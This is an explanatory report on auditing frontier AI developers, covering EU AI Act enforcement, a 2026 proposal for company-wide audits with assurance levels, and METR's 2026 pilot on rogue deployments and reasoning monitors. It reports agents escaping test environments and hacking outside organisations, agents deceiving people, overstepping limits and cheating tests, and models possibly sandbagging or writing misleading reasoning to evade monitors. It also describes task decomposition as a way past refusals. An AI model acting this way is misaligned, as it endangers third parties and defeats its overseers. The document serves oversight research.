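The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the work. When judging their independence, it has to consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a developer, and whether they have had a contract with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This precaution is sensible but could be awkward in practice, since many people with experience of testing frontier models gained it by working for the companies that build them. The regulation does not automatically exclude experts who have had such contracts.

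Article 92 covers access to the model, but does not give evaluators a right to interview the managers who approved its release or to search their offices. The Omnibus created a power closer to organisational inspection, but it applies to AI systems rather than models. If a company builds both a chatbot and the model behind it, AI Office officials investigating the chatbot may enter the company's premises, copy its records and question its staff. However, they may enter only premises in the EU. OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters in San Francisco, so many of the relevant meetings probably take place in offices the officials cannot enter.

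### Does the law answer the 2023 criticism?

In 2023, "Auditing large language models: a three-layered approach" criticised the draft Act for lacking organisational and model audits. The criticism is fairest for language models, because the Commission's original draft already had notified bodies examine the management systems of some high-risk providers. The final Act partly addresses the criticism.

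| | Who examines the organisation | Who examines the model or product |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric system without full use of standards | Notified body | Notified body |
| Hiring software and most other uses in Annex III | The provider | The provider |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | The developer; under the Code, with results reported to its board | The developer; under the Code, usually outside evaluators too; the Commission if it chooses |

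Only the biometric system is certain to get the kind of audit the researchers had in mind, in which an outsider examines both the organisation and the model and can trace a problem from one to the other. For general-purpose models, the law has done more to close the gap in model audits than the gap in organisational audits. Developers must now evaluate their models, and a public authority can repeat the evaluations with full access. The AI Office can request documents about a developer's management, but no independent party has to examine that management regularly.

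One could defend this arrangement on the grounds that the most dangerous capabilities are in the model and the Commission lacks the staff to audit every developer regularly. But an evaluator who examines only a model would struggle to find out whether the company tests its unreleased models properly or acts on bad results.

### What applies in December 2026

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus postponed them because the standards were not ready and many countries had been slow to set up the necessary authorities.

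| Rules | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | In force; the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, including biometrics and hiring | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |

Therefore, nobody needs an Annex VII certificate yet, and it is too early to judge how well the procedure works. Work on the standards continues, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

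Older systems can remain exempt for longer. If the casino company starts selling its software before 2 December 2027 and does not significantly change the design, it can keep selling it without a certificate. For high-risk systems intended for public authorities, providers and users must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

Enforcement has begun for general-purpose models. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million. Mätzler writes that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, with additional questions about Article 55 for developers of models with systemic risk.

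Accounts of these requests differ slightly. GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* says more than 30 companies received them. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* says that many received a separate set of questions about copyright. If Nemko Digital is right, fewer companies may have had to explain their security.

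In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). A journalist had asked about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own.

The following month, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked into outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), an OpenAI agent had escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations. The companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found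 them insufficient and asked for more. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

These questions concern both levels, but they are still requests for information. As of early December, there were no public reports of a completed Article 92 evaluation or of a fine on a model developer.

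Lawyers also disagree about whether the Act covers the incidents. The version of Article 2 in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies the Act to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and a model that escapes during testing may not be on the market yet. If the companies win that argument, the AI Office could examine the models they sell but might have to wait until they release a more capable one to examine it.

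## The 2026 proposal to audit whole companies at four levels of assurance

In January 2026 Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed independent audits of whole frontier AI developers, which EU law does not require. They published *Frontier AI Auditing* alongside the launch of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit founded by lead author Miles Brundage, who used to head policy research at OpenAI.

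AVERI's founding idea is that AI companies should not "grade their own homework", according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). AVERI raised $7.5 million, some of it from employees of AI companies, The Decoder reports. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that wants to make auditing possible and give companies reasons to accept audits. It planned pilot audits but does not aim to become a large audit firm.

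### Why the company is the unit of audit

The paper covers developers whose models are no more than a year behind the best available and who keep the weights private. Under its proposal, auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or sabotage, and harms that develop through people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence. Brundage and colleagues checked this list against the 300 latest entries in the AI Incident Database and found that it covered all of them except incidents that did little harm or did not involve frontier AI, such as those with self-driving cars. This supports their choice of risks, but it does not show that a company-wide audit would have prevented any of the incidents.

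These risks depend on how a model behaves, but also on which other models the company has, what it connects them to, who can access them and who decides when to release them. An auditor can therefore assess one part of a company correctly and still misjudge the danger the company poses. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways to make this kind of abstraction error.

Developers keep many versions of their models at once, including research models and versions adapted for particular customers. Auditors can easily end up examining the most visible or best-behaved one and missing a dangerous one, which the paper calls "portfolio blindness". For example, an auditor might test the public version of a coding assistant thoroughly and confirm that it refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the developer's security team uses a version with the refusals removed to look for holes in the company's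 own software. An employee with access to that version could get working attacks from it.

Changing a system's settings after an audit causes "configuration drift". During the audit, the assistant's filter blocks any request that scores above 0.5 on a scale of danger, and stops 95 of the auditor's 100 attack requests. Customers then complain that it also blocks legitimate work, so staff raise the threshold to 0.8, and the filter now stops only 60. An auditor who compared digital fingerprints of the tested model and the model on sale, as Gomez and colleagues suggest, would find a perfect match because the weights have not changed.

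Safe components can also form an unsafe system. For example, an assistant may refuse to break into a server, but its developer may sell an agent built on it that divides long jobs into small steps. The agent lists the programs on a server, looks up their known flaws, writes a test for one flaw and runs it. The model agrees to each step because it is ordinary work for a security engineer, but together the steps amount to a break-in. Testing the model alone can also overstate the risk, because a model that readily writes attacks may do little harm if strict controls limit who can use it.

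The last error is to assume that a company with a secure product also protects its internal systems. Users of the assistant have to log in, and the developer limits their requests and monitors them for abuse. But 400 employees and contractors can bypass all these protections by downloading the weights from a research server.

The security team's version and the exposed server make a stronger case for auditing the company than the other examples, because testing public products would never reveal them. A system-level audit could catch the relaxed filter and the unsafe agent by testing the products as customers use them and testing again after changes.

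A hospital that wants to know about one product may not need an assessment of the whole developer. Under the paper's proposal, auditors may examine a single part of the company if they state what would have to be true for that part to represent the whole.

Brundage has continued to argue for moving from auditing models to auditing organisations, including in an interview with Lawfare (Rozenshtein and Brundage, *Scaling Laws*, 2026). Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, who used to work on responsible AI at Meta, likewise argues that outside testing alone will not make frontier models safe (Broadband Breakfast, *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior*, 2026).

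### Models, governance and computing hardware

Brundage and colleagues want the lead auditor to look at a company through three "lenses". The first, models and systems, includes unreleased models, filters and the security measures around them. The second, governance, covers who makes decisions, how the company responds to incidents and whether its culture tolerates cutting corners. The third, computing hardware, covers how much the company has, how it is protected and what it is used for.

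Governance evidence helps an auditor decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence. If the manager who wrote a safety report would have lost a bonus by delaying the release, the auditor has a reason to repeat the tests behind the report.

Hardware records can reveal a model that nobody mentioned. Suppose a developer runs 23,000 chips for six months, which gives about 100 million chip-hours. It can account for 95 million of them through training, experiments and customer use. If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, the missing 5 million hours amount to

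5,000,000 × 3,600 × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 7 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is about 70% of the EU's 10²⁵ threshold for systemic risk. A 5% gap in the records could hide a substantial model, and a developer with more chips could hide a larger one. The gap might also come from poor record-keeping, which would itself be useful for the auditor to know. Brundage and colleagues accept that this accounting is technically hard, and that auditors at the lower levels will probably have to rely on the company's own account of how it uses its chips.

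### The four AI Assurance Levels

An AI Assurance Level (AAL) indicates how much confidence an audit supports, not how safe the company is. An auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are terrible.

| | AAL-1, limited | AAL-2, moderate | AAL-3, high | AAL-4, very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | Typically a few weeks | Months | Several years, ongoing | Continuous |
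| Access to systems | Several versions and settings of one system, through its programming interface | Grey-box access to one or more systems | White-box access to all models; detailed logs and computing records | Weights, training data, deployment settings and tamper-evident logs |
| Access to the organisation | Limited private information about the system and related decisions | Broader company practices, including safety cases | Any process or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety and security | Full access for several audit teams; inspections and interviews at short notice |
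| Methods | Standard tests and document review | Repeating company tests, checking safety cases, confirming which version is in use | Automated monitoring, periodic technical investigations, review of major decisions as they happen | Hardware checks, rewards for whistleblowers, attacks on the audit's own verification tools |

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough.

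An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, basic failures in safeguards, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor will probably miss abilities that take skill to draw out, staff who ignore the documented procedure, secret models and deliberate concealment. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that some other professions would not call work at this level an audit.

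At AAL-2, auditors rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They can detect careless safety work, basic security failures and selective reporting. For example, a company might report that its model completed 2% of a set of hacking tasks, and leave out a run in which it completed 30% with more computing time. An auditor who repeated the tests with both amounts of computing time would find the difference. But AAL-2 auditors can miss problems in systems they did not sample, and they are less likely to detect fraud than honest mistakes.

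AAL-3 auditors try to rule out deception as well as subtle mistakes. They can investigate suspicions in any part of the company and watch for undisclosed training. At AAL-4, they assume the company is trying to deceive them. Several teams work independently, which should help if one team's tools or assumptions are wrong. Even then, some acts would be hard to detect, such as carrying weights out of a data centre on a USB stick.

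The paper recommends AAL-1 for all frontier developers, with AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. The most advanced could be defined as companies that, within the past year, have produced a system no more than three months behind the best.

### One claim at two levels

Suppose a developer claims that its model cannot help with novel cyberattacks. The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that, in three weeks of testing, the auditor found "no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks". The paper's AAL-2 example concerns repeated tests and a release procedure. Adapted to the same claim, it might read:

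> Over five months, we repeated the company's hacking tests and got similar results. We confirmed that customers receive the version we tested and that managers followed the release procedure. We found no sign that this version can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. We did not examine the company's internal models.

Neither auditor says that the model "cannot" help. If the model fails to help in all of 200 independent attempts, an auditor can be 95% confident that its success rate on attempts of that kind is below about 1.5% (3 ÷ 200), but an attacker could make thousands of attempts or find a better method. The AAL-2 auditor reaches a stronger conclusion, having checked the company's evidence and confirmed that the result applies to the product on sale, but also reports more about what the audit left out.

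### The forecasts and the position in December 2026

Brundage and colleagues thought that AAL-1 audits had already begun, and counted METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk among the first. They described AAL-3 as at least very difficult at the time and AAL-4 as apparently infeasible. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon.

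Outside assessment expanded during 2026. METR ran a company-level pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were working more with outside evaluators. AVERI's own plans for pilots were modest. Brundage wrote that the goal was to go "from 0 to 1 rather than 1 to 100".

Some of the technology for the higher levels also advanced. By January, researchers had used secure computing environments to test models without revealing either side's secrets, but only on small models not in commercial use. By August, a confidential biosecurity test needed just over a minute of secure computation, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). Google DeepMind researchers wrote that in such testing, "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

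That protects the test questions, but an AAL-3 auditor also needs proof of what the company trained and what it left out. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed how to produce such evidence without unrestricted access to weights. Their subjects included cryptographic proofs and sensors for computing hardware. These are still largely research problems, so AAL-3 looks unlikely to be ready in early 2027.

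The delay matters because the paper expected only "at least a few months" before AI systems could scheme in sophisticated ways to undermine an audit, and those months have passed. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them.

### A lead auditor and specialist subcontractors

Few organisations can test a model for hacking abilities, break into a data centre's network and judge a board's decisions. Brundage and colleagues therefore want a lead auditor to hire specialists for each task and combine their findings.

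In the example of the coding assistant, one subcontractor might find that the model can write working attacks once its filter is off. Another might find that contractors can download the weights. Each could rate its finding as moderate, the first because the filter is normally on and the second because it does not know what the model can do. The lead auditor, seeing both findings, would recognise that a contractor could obtain a tool for cyberattacks by downloading the weights.

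This arrangement makes it less likely that two firms will both leave something unchecked, as could happen with the training data under the 2023 proposal. The lead auditor must see the security findings even if the company hired the security testers separately. The paper warns that using many subcontractors can still lead to uneven quality and unclear responsibility.

### Independence and payment

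Brundage and colleagues, like the 2023 proposal, call for external auditors. They say audit firms should not depend on one client for much of their revenue and should keep auditing separate from consulting. They cite the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting before collapsing in scandal.

Lead auditors should not directly own shares in the company they audit. Other team members may own shares if they disclose them, because many frontier AI experts do and excluding them all could leave too few auditors. This is a practical compromise, but a specialist who owns shares could still influence the technical finding on which the lead auditor relies.

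An auditor's fee should not depend on the result, but this is not enough, because an auditor may still be lenient with a company in the hope of being hired again. Insurers, regulators or customers could pay for audits instead, or an industry-wide levy could fund them. The paper does not choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work, but it calls for progress by the end of 2026.

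In September, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposed a body to handle accreditation and funding. It said that safety claims still relied entirely on evaluations by companies or by assessors the companies had chosen. This overstates the case, because British and American government institutes also test models, though developers take part voluntarily.

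Concerns about evaluators go beyond money. In *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, Curi (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in AI risk. A register of shares and past jobs would do little to address that criticism. Hiring several teams with different backgrounds might help more, though the proposal requires multiple teams only at AAL-4.

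### Findings that expire

Every certificate would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, its safety settings and how customers access it. If one of these changes materially, the certificate would lose its status or drop to a lower level until the auditor has reviewed the change. The paper also proposes more frequent checks for the parts of the company that change faster.

In the filter example, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 would trigger a review. Deciding what to do about small changes is harder. Accountants have established ways to judge whether an error is large enough to matter, but Brundage and colleagues note that AI auditors have not agreed on an equivalent. If every adjustment suspended the certificate, it would rarely be valid. But if only a fall of three percentage points in the filter's success rate triggered a review, staff could make ten changes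 that each lowered the rate by one point, taking it from 95% to 85% without a review. Auditors could prevent this by comparing each new version with the one they audited rather than the previous one.

### Cost, secrets, staff and standards

Brundage and colleagues estimate that engagements lasting several weeks to a few months cost $300,000 to $600,000. An AAL-2 audit might cost $1 million or more, and an AAL-3 or AAL-4 audit might cost several million dollars a year. They expect automation to reduce these costs, although auditors may spend the savings on more testing.

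A company that spends billions on computing can afford this, but a small developer might cancel a product instead. Careful companies could also lose ground to rivals that refuse to be audited. The paper proposes starting with pressure from insurers and government buyers, and eventually making audits compulsory. California and dozens of countries now want mandatory audits, according to CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

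Auditors with deep access could also leak a company's secrets or become targets for spies. Brundage and colleagues suggest background checks, monitored computers and work on the company's premises. In the longer term, a company might use zero-knowledge proofs, which use cryptography to prove a statement about data without revealing the data. Brundage and colleagues also suggest dividing secrets among several auditors. This would limit the damage from a leak but, like tiered access, could stop the lead auditor from connecting related findings.

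There may not be enough auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worked full-time on independent assessment of frontier AI in early 2026, with perhaps 21 to 50 at METR and 15 to 20 at Apollo Research. Auditing six developers at AAL-3 would take 180 people if each developer needed a permanent team of 30. They think the field could already provide lower-level audits widely, but not high-level audits for every company. They propose accrediting auditors and training academics to work on audits part-time.

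A more basic difficulty is the lack of standards. A company's own safety policy may be weak, and existing laws contain few detailed safety requirements for an auditor to use instead. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* even reported that no standards existed for auditing AI's safety and security. One standard, AEF-1, does cover how evaluators work, including their independence and what they disclose, but it does not specify how safe a model must be. Until someone does, two companies could both pass AAL-2 audits while accepting very different risks.

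Detailed standards could create another problem by turning audits into box-ticking. Companies would learn to satisfy each requirement, and the requirements would go out of date as AI changed. Brundage and colleagues would keep the goals general and let auditors choose their methods. They also want a body like the PCAOB to inspect auditors' work, for example by having another team repeat an audit. Experience in accounting only partly supports this plan. The paper reports that PCAOB inspections have repeatedly raised concerns about box-ticking among financial auditors, so inspections can expose the habit without ending it.

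### Could a company-wide audit weaken the technical work?

Auditors with a fixed budget have to give up some depth to cover more of a company. Suppose an AAL-2 audit costs $1 million and the lead auditor spends 40% of that on governance, security and hardware. Dividing the remaining $600,000 equally among six models leaves $100,000 to test each one, a third of the lowest price the paper gives for a shorter engagement. The company would have a higher assurance level, but any one of its models might have been tested less than in an AAL-1 audit.

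The auditors could use what they learn about the company to spend more of the money on testing the version without refusals, which an auditor examining only the public assistant would not know about. This is the strongest technical argument for auditing the whole company, because extra tests of the wrong model are of little use. The paper also adds technical requirements at each level, so an AAL-3 auditor cannot replace white-box access with interviews.

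Brundage and colleagues found that outside assessors mostly examined models, and they knew of no independent assessment of a frontier developer's safety culture. The focus could shift away from technical work if large accounting or law firms became lead auditors, since their staff know more about committees and documents than about drawing out a model's hidden abilities.

A single grade for the whole company could hide such a change. The paper requires auditors to report their scope, exclusions and reasoning, but a busy customer may read only "AAL-2". Auditors could reduce this risk by publishing a separate level for each lens and listing how much testing each model received. A customer could then see, for example, that an auditor had spent months examining the company's governance but only three days testing its most capable model.

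## METR's 2026 pilot at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI

Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, METR examined how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents internally, and whether those agents could escape the companies' control. The assessment began a month after Brundage and colleagues proposed auditing whole companies. METR published the results on 19 May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

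METR did not tie the assessment to the release of any model. A developer can use a model on its own code and servers long before releasing it to customers. A test at release would come too late to prevent harm during that period.

### From testing models to assessing companies

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit that studies the most advanced AI agents to find out whether their developers are on track to lose control of them. It used to mostly measure what agents can do on a computer. More recently, it has also studied whether agents might do things nobody intended, and whether anyone could detect and stop them.

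Donations pay for most of METR's work, and a small part of its income comes from advising the European AI Office. METR has not accepted money from AI companies, and it refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, although the companies give it free use of their models. Unlike Enron's auditor, METR has no fees to lose by upsetting a company, but it can't do this kind of work unless the companies give it access.

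METR used to avoid calling its work auditing. In *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it wrote that nobody should consider its early tests of GPT-4 and Claude to be audits. Under confidentiality agreements, METR had no right to tell outsiders what it found. It also lacked the access it needed for a proper evaluation, and nobody formally expected the results to influence the companies' decisions about release.

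The pilot grew out of METR's later evaluations, especially its 2025 assessment of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) announced that the organisation would periodically assess the risk of losing control at "each company as an entity" and combine the results into public reports on the industry. METR said it could use about $5 million for this work in 2026.

Three METR employees are listed as co-authors on Brundage and colleagues' paper, so the two teams did not arrive at their shared focus on the company independently.

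### Private reports before a public one

Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw "chain of thought", the working a model writes out before it answers. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how its staff used and monitored them, and how fast its AI was improving.

METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which of their secrets METR could disclose, and METR wrote the joint public report. It sent the companies a draft a week before publication, but only as a courtesy, and made minor edits in response to their comments.

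Nobody had run a process like this before, so METR and the companies had to work out the terms as they went. METR's law firm, Neal & Leroy, helped structure and negotiate the agreements (Neal & Leroy, 2026).

The pilot also gave METR confidential information from four competitors. METR's *How We Protect Confidential Information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which limits who may see the information even within METR. This precaution was sensible, because in March 2026 attackers stole a key that let them run public models at METR's expense, and in May METR caught others probing its systems. METR (2026) believes they reached no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses and spent more on security.

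### Means, motive and opportunity

METR wanted to know whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", which it defines as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. For example, an agent working on a company's servers might launch unapproved copies of itself. METR borrowed three questions from criminal investigation and answered each with evidence from both the models and the companies. The table draws on METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which summarises the findings.

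| Question | Evidence from models | Evidence from companies | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Means: what harmful actions could agents take? | Six benchmarks and eight open-ended tasks | How staff used agents | Agents did significant engineering work, but were much weaker at strategy, stealth and anticipating adversaries |
| Motive: might they try? | Cheating in METR's own tests | Incidents reported privately, training incentives, companies' own tests | Agents routinely deceived people or overstepped limits to complete hard tasks |
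| Opportunity: could an attempt succeed? | Performance on four benchmarks without written reasoning | Model architecture, monitoring arrangements, known cases of misleading reasoning | Monitoring caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied |

In one of the benchmarks, MirrorCode, an agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the original code. Agents could complete some tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. They did best where progress was easy to check, such as when a program's output is either right or wrong. The open-ended tasks ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight.

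METR judged motive by rating how far an agent had knowingly exceeded its instructions and what it had done to conceal this. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The incidents instead suggest that an agent might break rules to finish a task, or to look as if it had finished.

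The evidence on motive depends partly on the evidence on opportunity, because a company can report only the incidents it notices. Suppose agents misbehave 100 times at each of two companies, and one company's monitors catch 80 cases while the other's catch 20. If METR counted only reported incidents, the second company's agents would appear to misbehave a quarter as often. METR could partly correct for this by observing the same models in its own tests.

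METR had more direct evidence about monitoring at Anthropic than at the other three companies. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing part of its monitoring and security systems. METR reported that the researcher found several new vulnerabilities, but it judged that models at the time would find it very hard to defeat the monitors. An Anthropic employee had started this collaboration separately from the pilot. METR did no such exercise at Google, Meta or OpenAI as part of the pilot, so it had to rely more on what those companies told it about their monitoring.

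### A conclusion that needed both kinds of evidence

METR concluded that monitoring the models' written reasoning was likely to work, because the most advanced models needed that reasoning for hard tasks. To support this conclusion, METR had to examine both the models and the companies.

The first step was to test how well the models performed without writing out their reasoning. As a hypothetical example, a model might solve 80 of 100 hard problems when it can write out its reasoning, but only 10 when it has to answer immediately. A gap that large would suggest that the model needs the written steps, so anyone reading them would have a good chance of seeing what it was doing.

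The test alone is not conclusive, because a model might perform badly on purpose or be able to reason without writing in ways the benchmarks did not detect. METR therefore also used information about how the companies had built their models. In a standard language model, each new word passes through a fixed number of processing layers, so a long calculation has to continue from one word to the next. METR found that none of the companies' most capable models could carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down.

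Even reasoning that a model needs can mislead the reader. If a developer rewards reasoning that looks clear and harmless, the model may learn to write a harmless-sounding account of whatever it is doing. The text might not reveal this, so METR needed to know what the developer had rewarded. The companies said they had not intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR also ran experiments to see how misleading the reasoning could be.

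The companies' statements are the weakest part of this argument, and a financial auditor would not accept them alone. An auditor could also read the code that calculates a model's rewards and check it against a sample of training logs. The word "intentionally" leaves open the possibility that a company did it by accident.

### Small rogue deployments, but not robust ones

METR combined its answers into a judgement about the agents that the four companies were using in February and March 2026.

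| Could internal agents… | METR's judgement |
|---|---|
| start a small rogue deployment? | Plausibly yes |
| hide a large one from an active investigation by the company? | No |
| keep one going despite a high-priority effort to shut it down? | No |

METR considers this an advance on its earlier work because it could state a limit on the risk without its earlier caveats. But the two reassuring answers assume that the company is already investigating or trying to shut the agents down. The investigation that would expose a larger deployment won't start unless someone notices the first small one. An organisational auditor would ask who could order such an investigation, what evidence they would need, and how quickly staff could switch the agents off. A company could test this by planting a harmless set of unauthorised agents and timing its own response.

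The reassuring answers also depend on the agents' limited abilities at the time. METR expected agents to improve quickly and rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. The report came out nine weeks after the assessment window closed, more than half the 110 days that Gomez and colleagues give as the typical gap between major model releases. By then, the companies might already have replaced the agents that METR assessed.

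Later events fit METR's forecast. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (2026), Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien write that agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May and soon reached the internet, and that agents started hacking other companies in July. All three are campaigners who believe that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but other accounts also describe the attack on one of those companies, Hugging Face. The incidents suggest that METR's conclusions were useful for only a short time, but they do not show that it misjudged the agents of February and March.

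### What the companies could keep out

METR writes that it did not design the pilot "to provide robust accountability", and it discloses several terms and choices that favoured the companies.

Any company could leave without public notice until it approved the disclosure of its non-public information. If a fifth company had joined, read a damning private report and withdrawn, the public report could have looked the same. Companies with more to hide have more reason to leave, so the four that stayed may not be typical of the industry. The right to leave also gave each company some leverage over METR, which would have lost part of its study if one had left.

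The companies could redact or anonymise any of their non-public information. METR disclosed a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it admits was subjective. It says the companies removed some interesting details that supported its main claims, and that it did not mark every such removal. Readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement that no unmarked redaction was important to its conclusions.

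METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Any careful auditor would drop a claim they could not defend, but METR links these choices to its need for good relations with the companies, which is more worrying. It says this need also influenced the decision to allow silent exits and made it slower to object to redactions.

METR tried to avoid inviting comparisons between companies, which may matter most to readers who want to hold a particular company to account. METR found that monitoring varied in quality. That could mean that three companies monitored their agents well and one did it badly, but a customer or regulator could not tell which company needed to improve. The Netherlands Court of Audit, by contrast, named every agency.

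But unlike METR, which relied on companies volunteering, the Court had a legal mandate. Some of the companies might have refused to take part under stricter terms, and a public comparison might have discouraged companies from joining again. METR could still raise a company's particular weaknesses in its private report. That helps if the company wants to fix them, but nobody outside would know if the company did nothing.

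### What the companies could not veto

Under earlier agreements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. The pilot agreements gave no company the right to approve the joint report. A company that disliked the finding about monitoring could remove the details of its own system, but it could not stop METR from publishing the finding.

This is an improvement, especially over the tests of GPT-4 and Claude, which METR had no right to discuss publicly. It also shows why auditors need to be free to publish their evidence as well as their conclusions. If a company can remove the evidence, outsiders have to trust the auditor's judgement because they can't examine the reasons for it.

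The companies' concession did not become a general rule. In September, Anthropic could review and edit METR's (2026) summary of its tests of Claude Opus 5.5 before release. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic also had the right to veto that review, though it made no redactions.

### Which assurance level did the pilot reach?

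METR's summary of the pilot does not use the assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues published before it began, so any grade is an interpretation. The pilot seems closest to AAL-1, the lowest level, although it covered more of each company than an AAL-1 audit normally would.

| Feature of the pilot | Closest level |
|---|---|
| Four-week assessment window | AAL-1 |
| Access to internal models and their raw reasoning | AAL-1 |
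| Reliance on company statements about training | AAL-1 |
| Information on internal use, monitoring and past incidents | AAL-2 |
| Three weeks of testing inside one company | AAL-2, for Anthropic only |

Access to the models' raw reasoning does not raise the pilot's grade above AAL-1, because Brundage and colleagues already expect an AAL-1 auditor to have it. METR's summaries of the pilot do not describe two checks expected at AAL-2: repeating some of the company's own tests, and confirming that the models supplied for testing match the ones in use. Without that confirmation, METR could not rule out that a company had supplied something other than its most capable model.

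There is a case for grading the pilot AAL-2. An AAL-1 audit supports few conclusions about the company beyond the system under test, whereas METR drew conclusions about how companies used agents internally. METR also disclosed its terms of engagement and took no money from the companies, which helps to meet AAL-2's stronger independence requirements. Brundage and colleagues had expected AAL-2 audits to become feasible in early to mid-2026, when the pilot took place. The case would be stronger if METR had tested monitoring at all four companies as it did at Anthropic.

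The pilot is also hard to place on a scale designed for audits, because METR asked its own question about a single type of risk instead of checking the companies against a standard. Ajeya Cotra, a member of METR's technical staff, worries more generally in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. AI companies rarely make standardised safety claims that can be clearly confirmed or refuted, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. Cotra gave a personal view and did not discuss the pilot's grade, but the argument suggests that more access alone would not have made the pilot a high-assurance audit.

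### The repeat planned for late 2026

METR designed the process to be repeated periodically, and in May it tentatively planned a second round for late 2026. As of 5 December, the work featured on its website did not include a second Frontier Risk Report. METR may have started the second round without publishing anything yet, since the first report took three months from the start of the assessment.

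METR has continued to work with individual companies. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a report on how far AI is speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

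METR's website also lists Amazon as a partner in piloting frontier risk assessments but gives no date for that work. Amazon was not among the four companies in the May report.

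## Reviews of Anthropic's risk report and assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 14 August 2026 Anthropic published a risk report, its own written argument about how much risk its models pose and why. METR, which had finished its pilot at four companies that spring, reviewed two parts of the report. For the first review, published on 20 October, METR read only the report's internal version. For the second, published on 5 November, it also used internal data and interviews from eleven weeks of work at Anthropic. That autumn, Anthropic and OpenAI began to admit embedded assessors, outside evaluators who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, documents and staff.

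### Anthropic's case that the risk is low

Anthropic's risk report is 186 pages long and covers the company's models up to 15 July. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a cybersecurity commentary, Anthropic raised two of its four risk ratings, though neither went above "low". It raised the rating for misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developer's intentions, from "very low" to "low". It kept automated research at "low" but with less confidence, because its models had become too capable for its best tests to measure.

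The argument about misalignment in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has eight claims. The first five, in paraphrase, are:

1. The models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly.
2. The expected harm from faults Anthropic already knows about is low.
3. Severe hidden faults that affect a model's behaviour everywhere are very unlikely.
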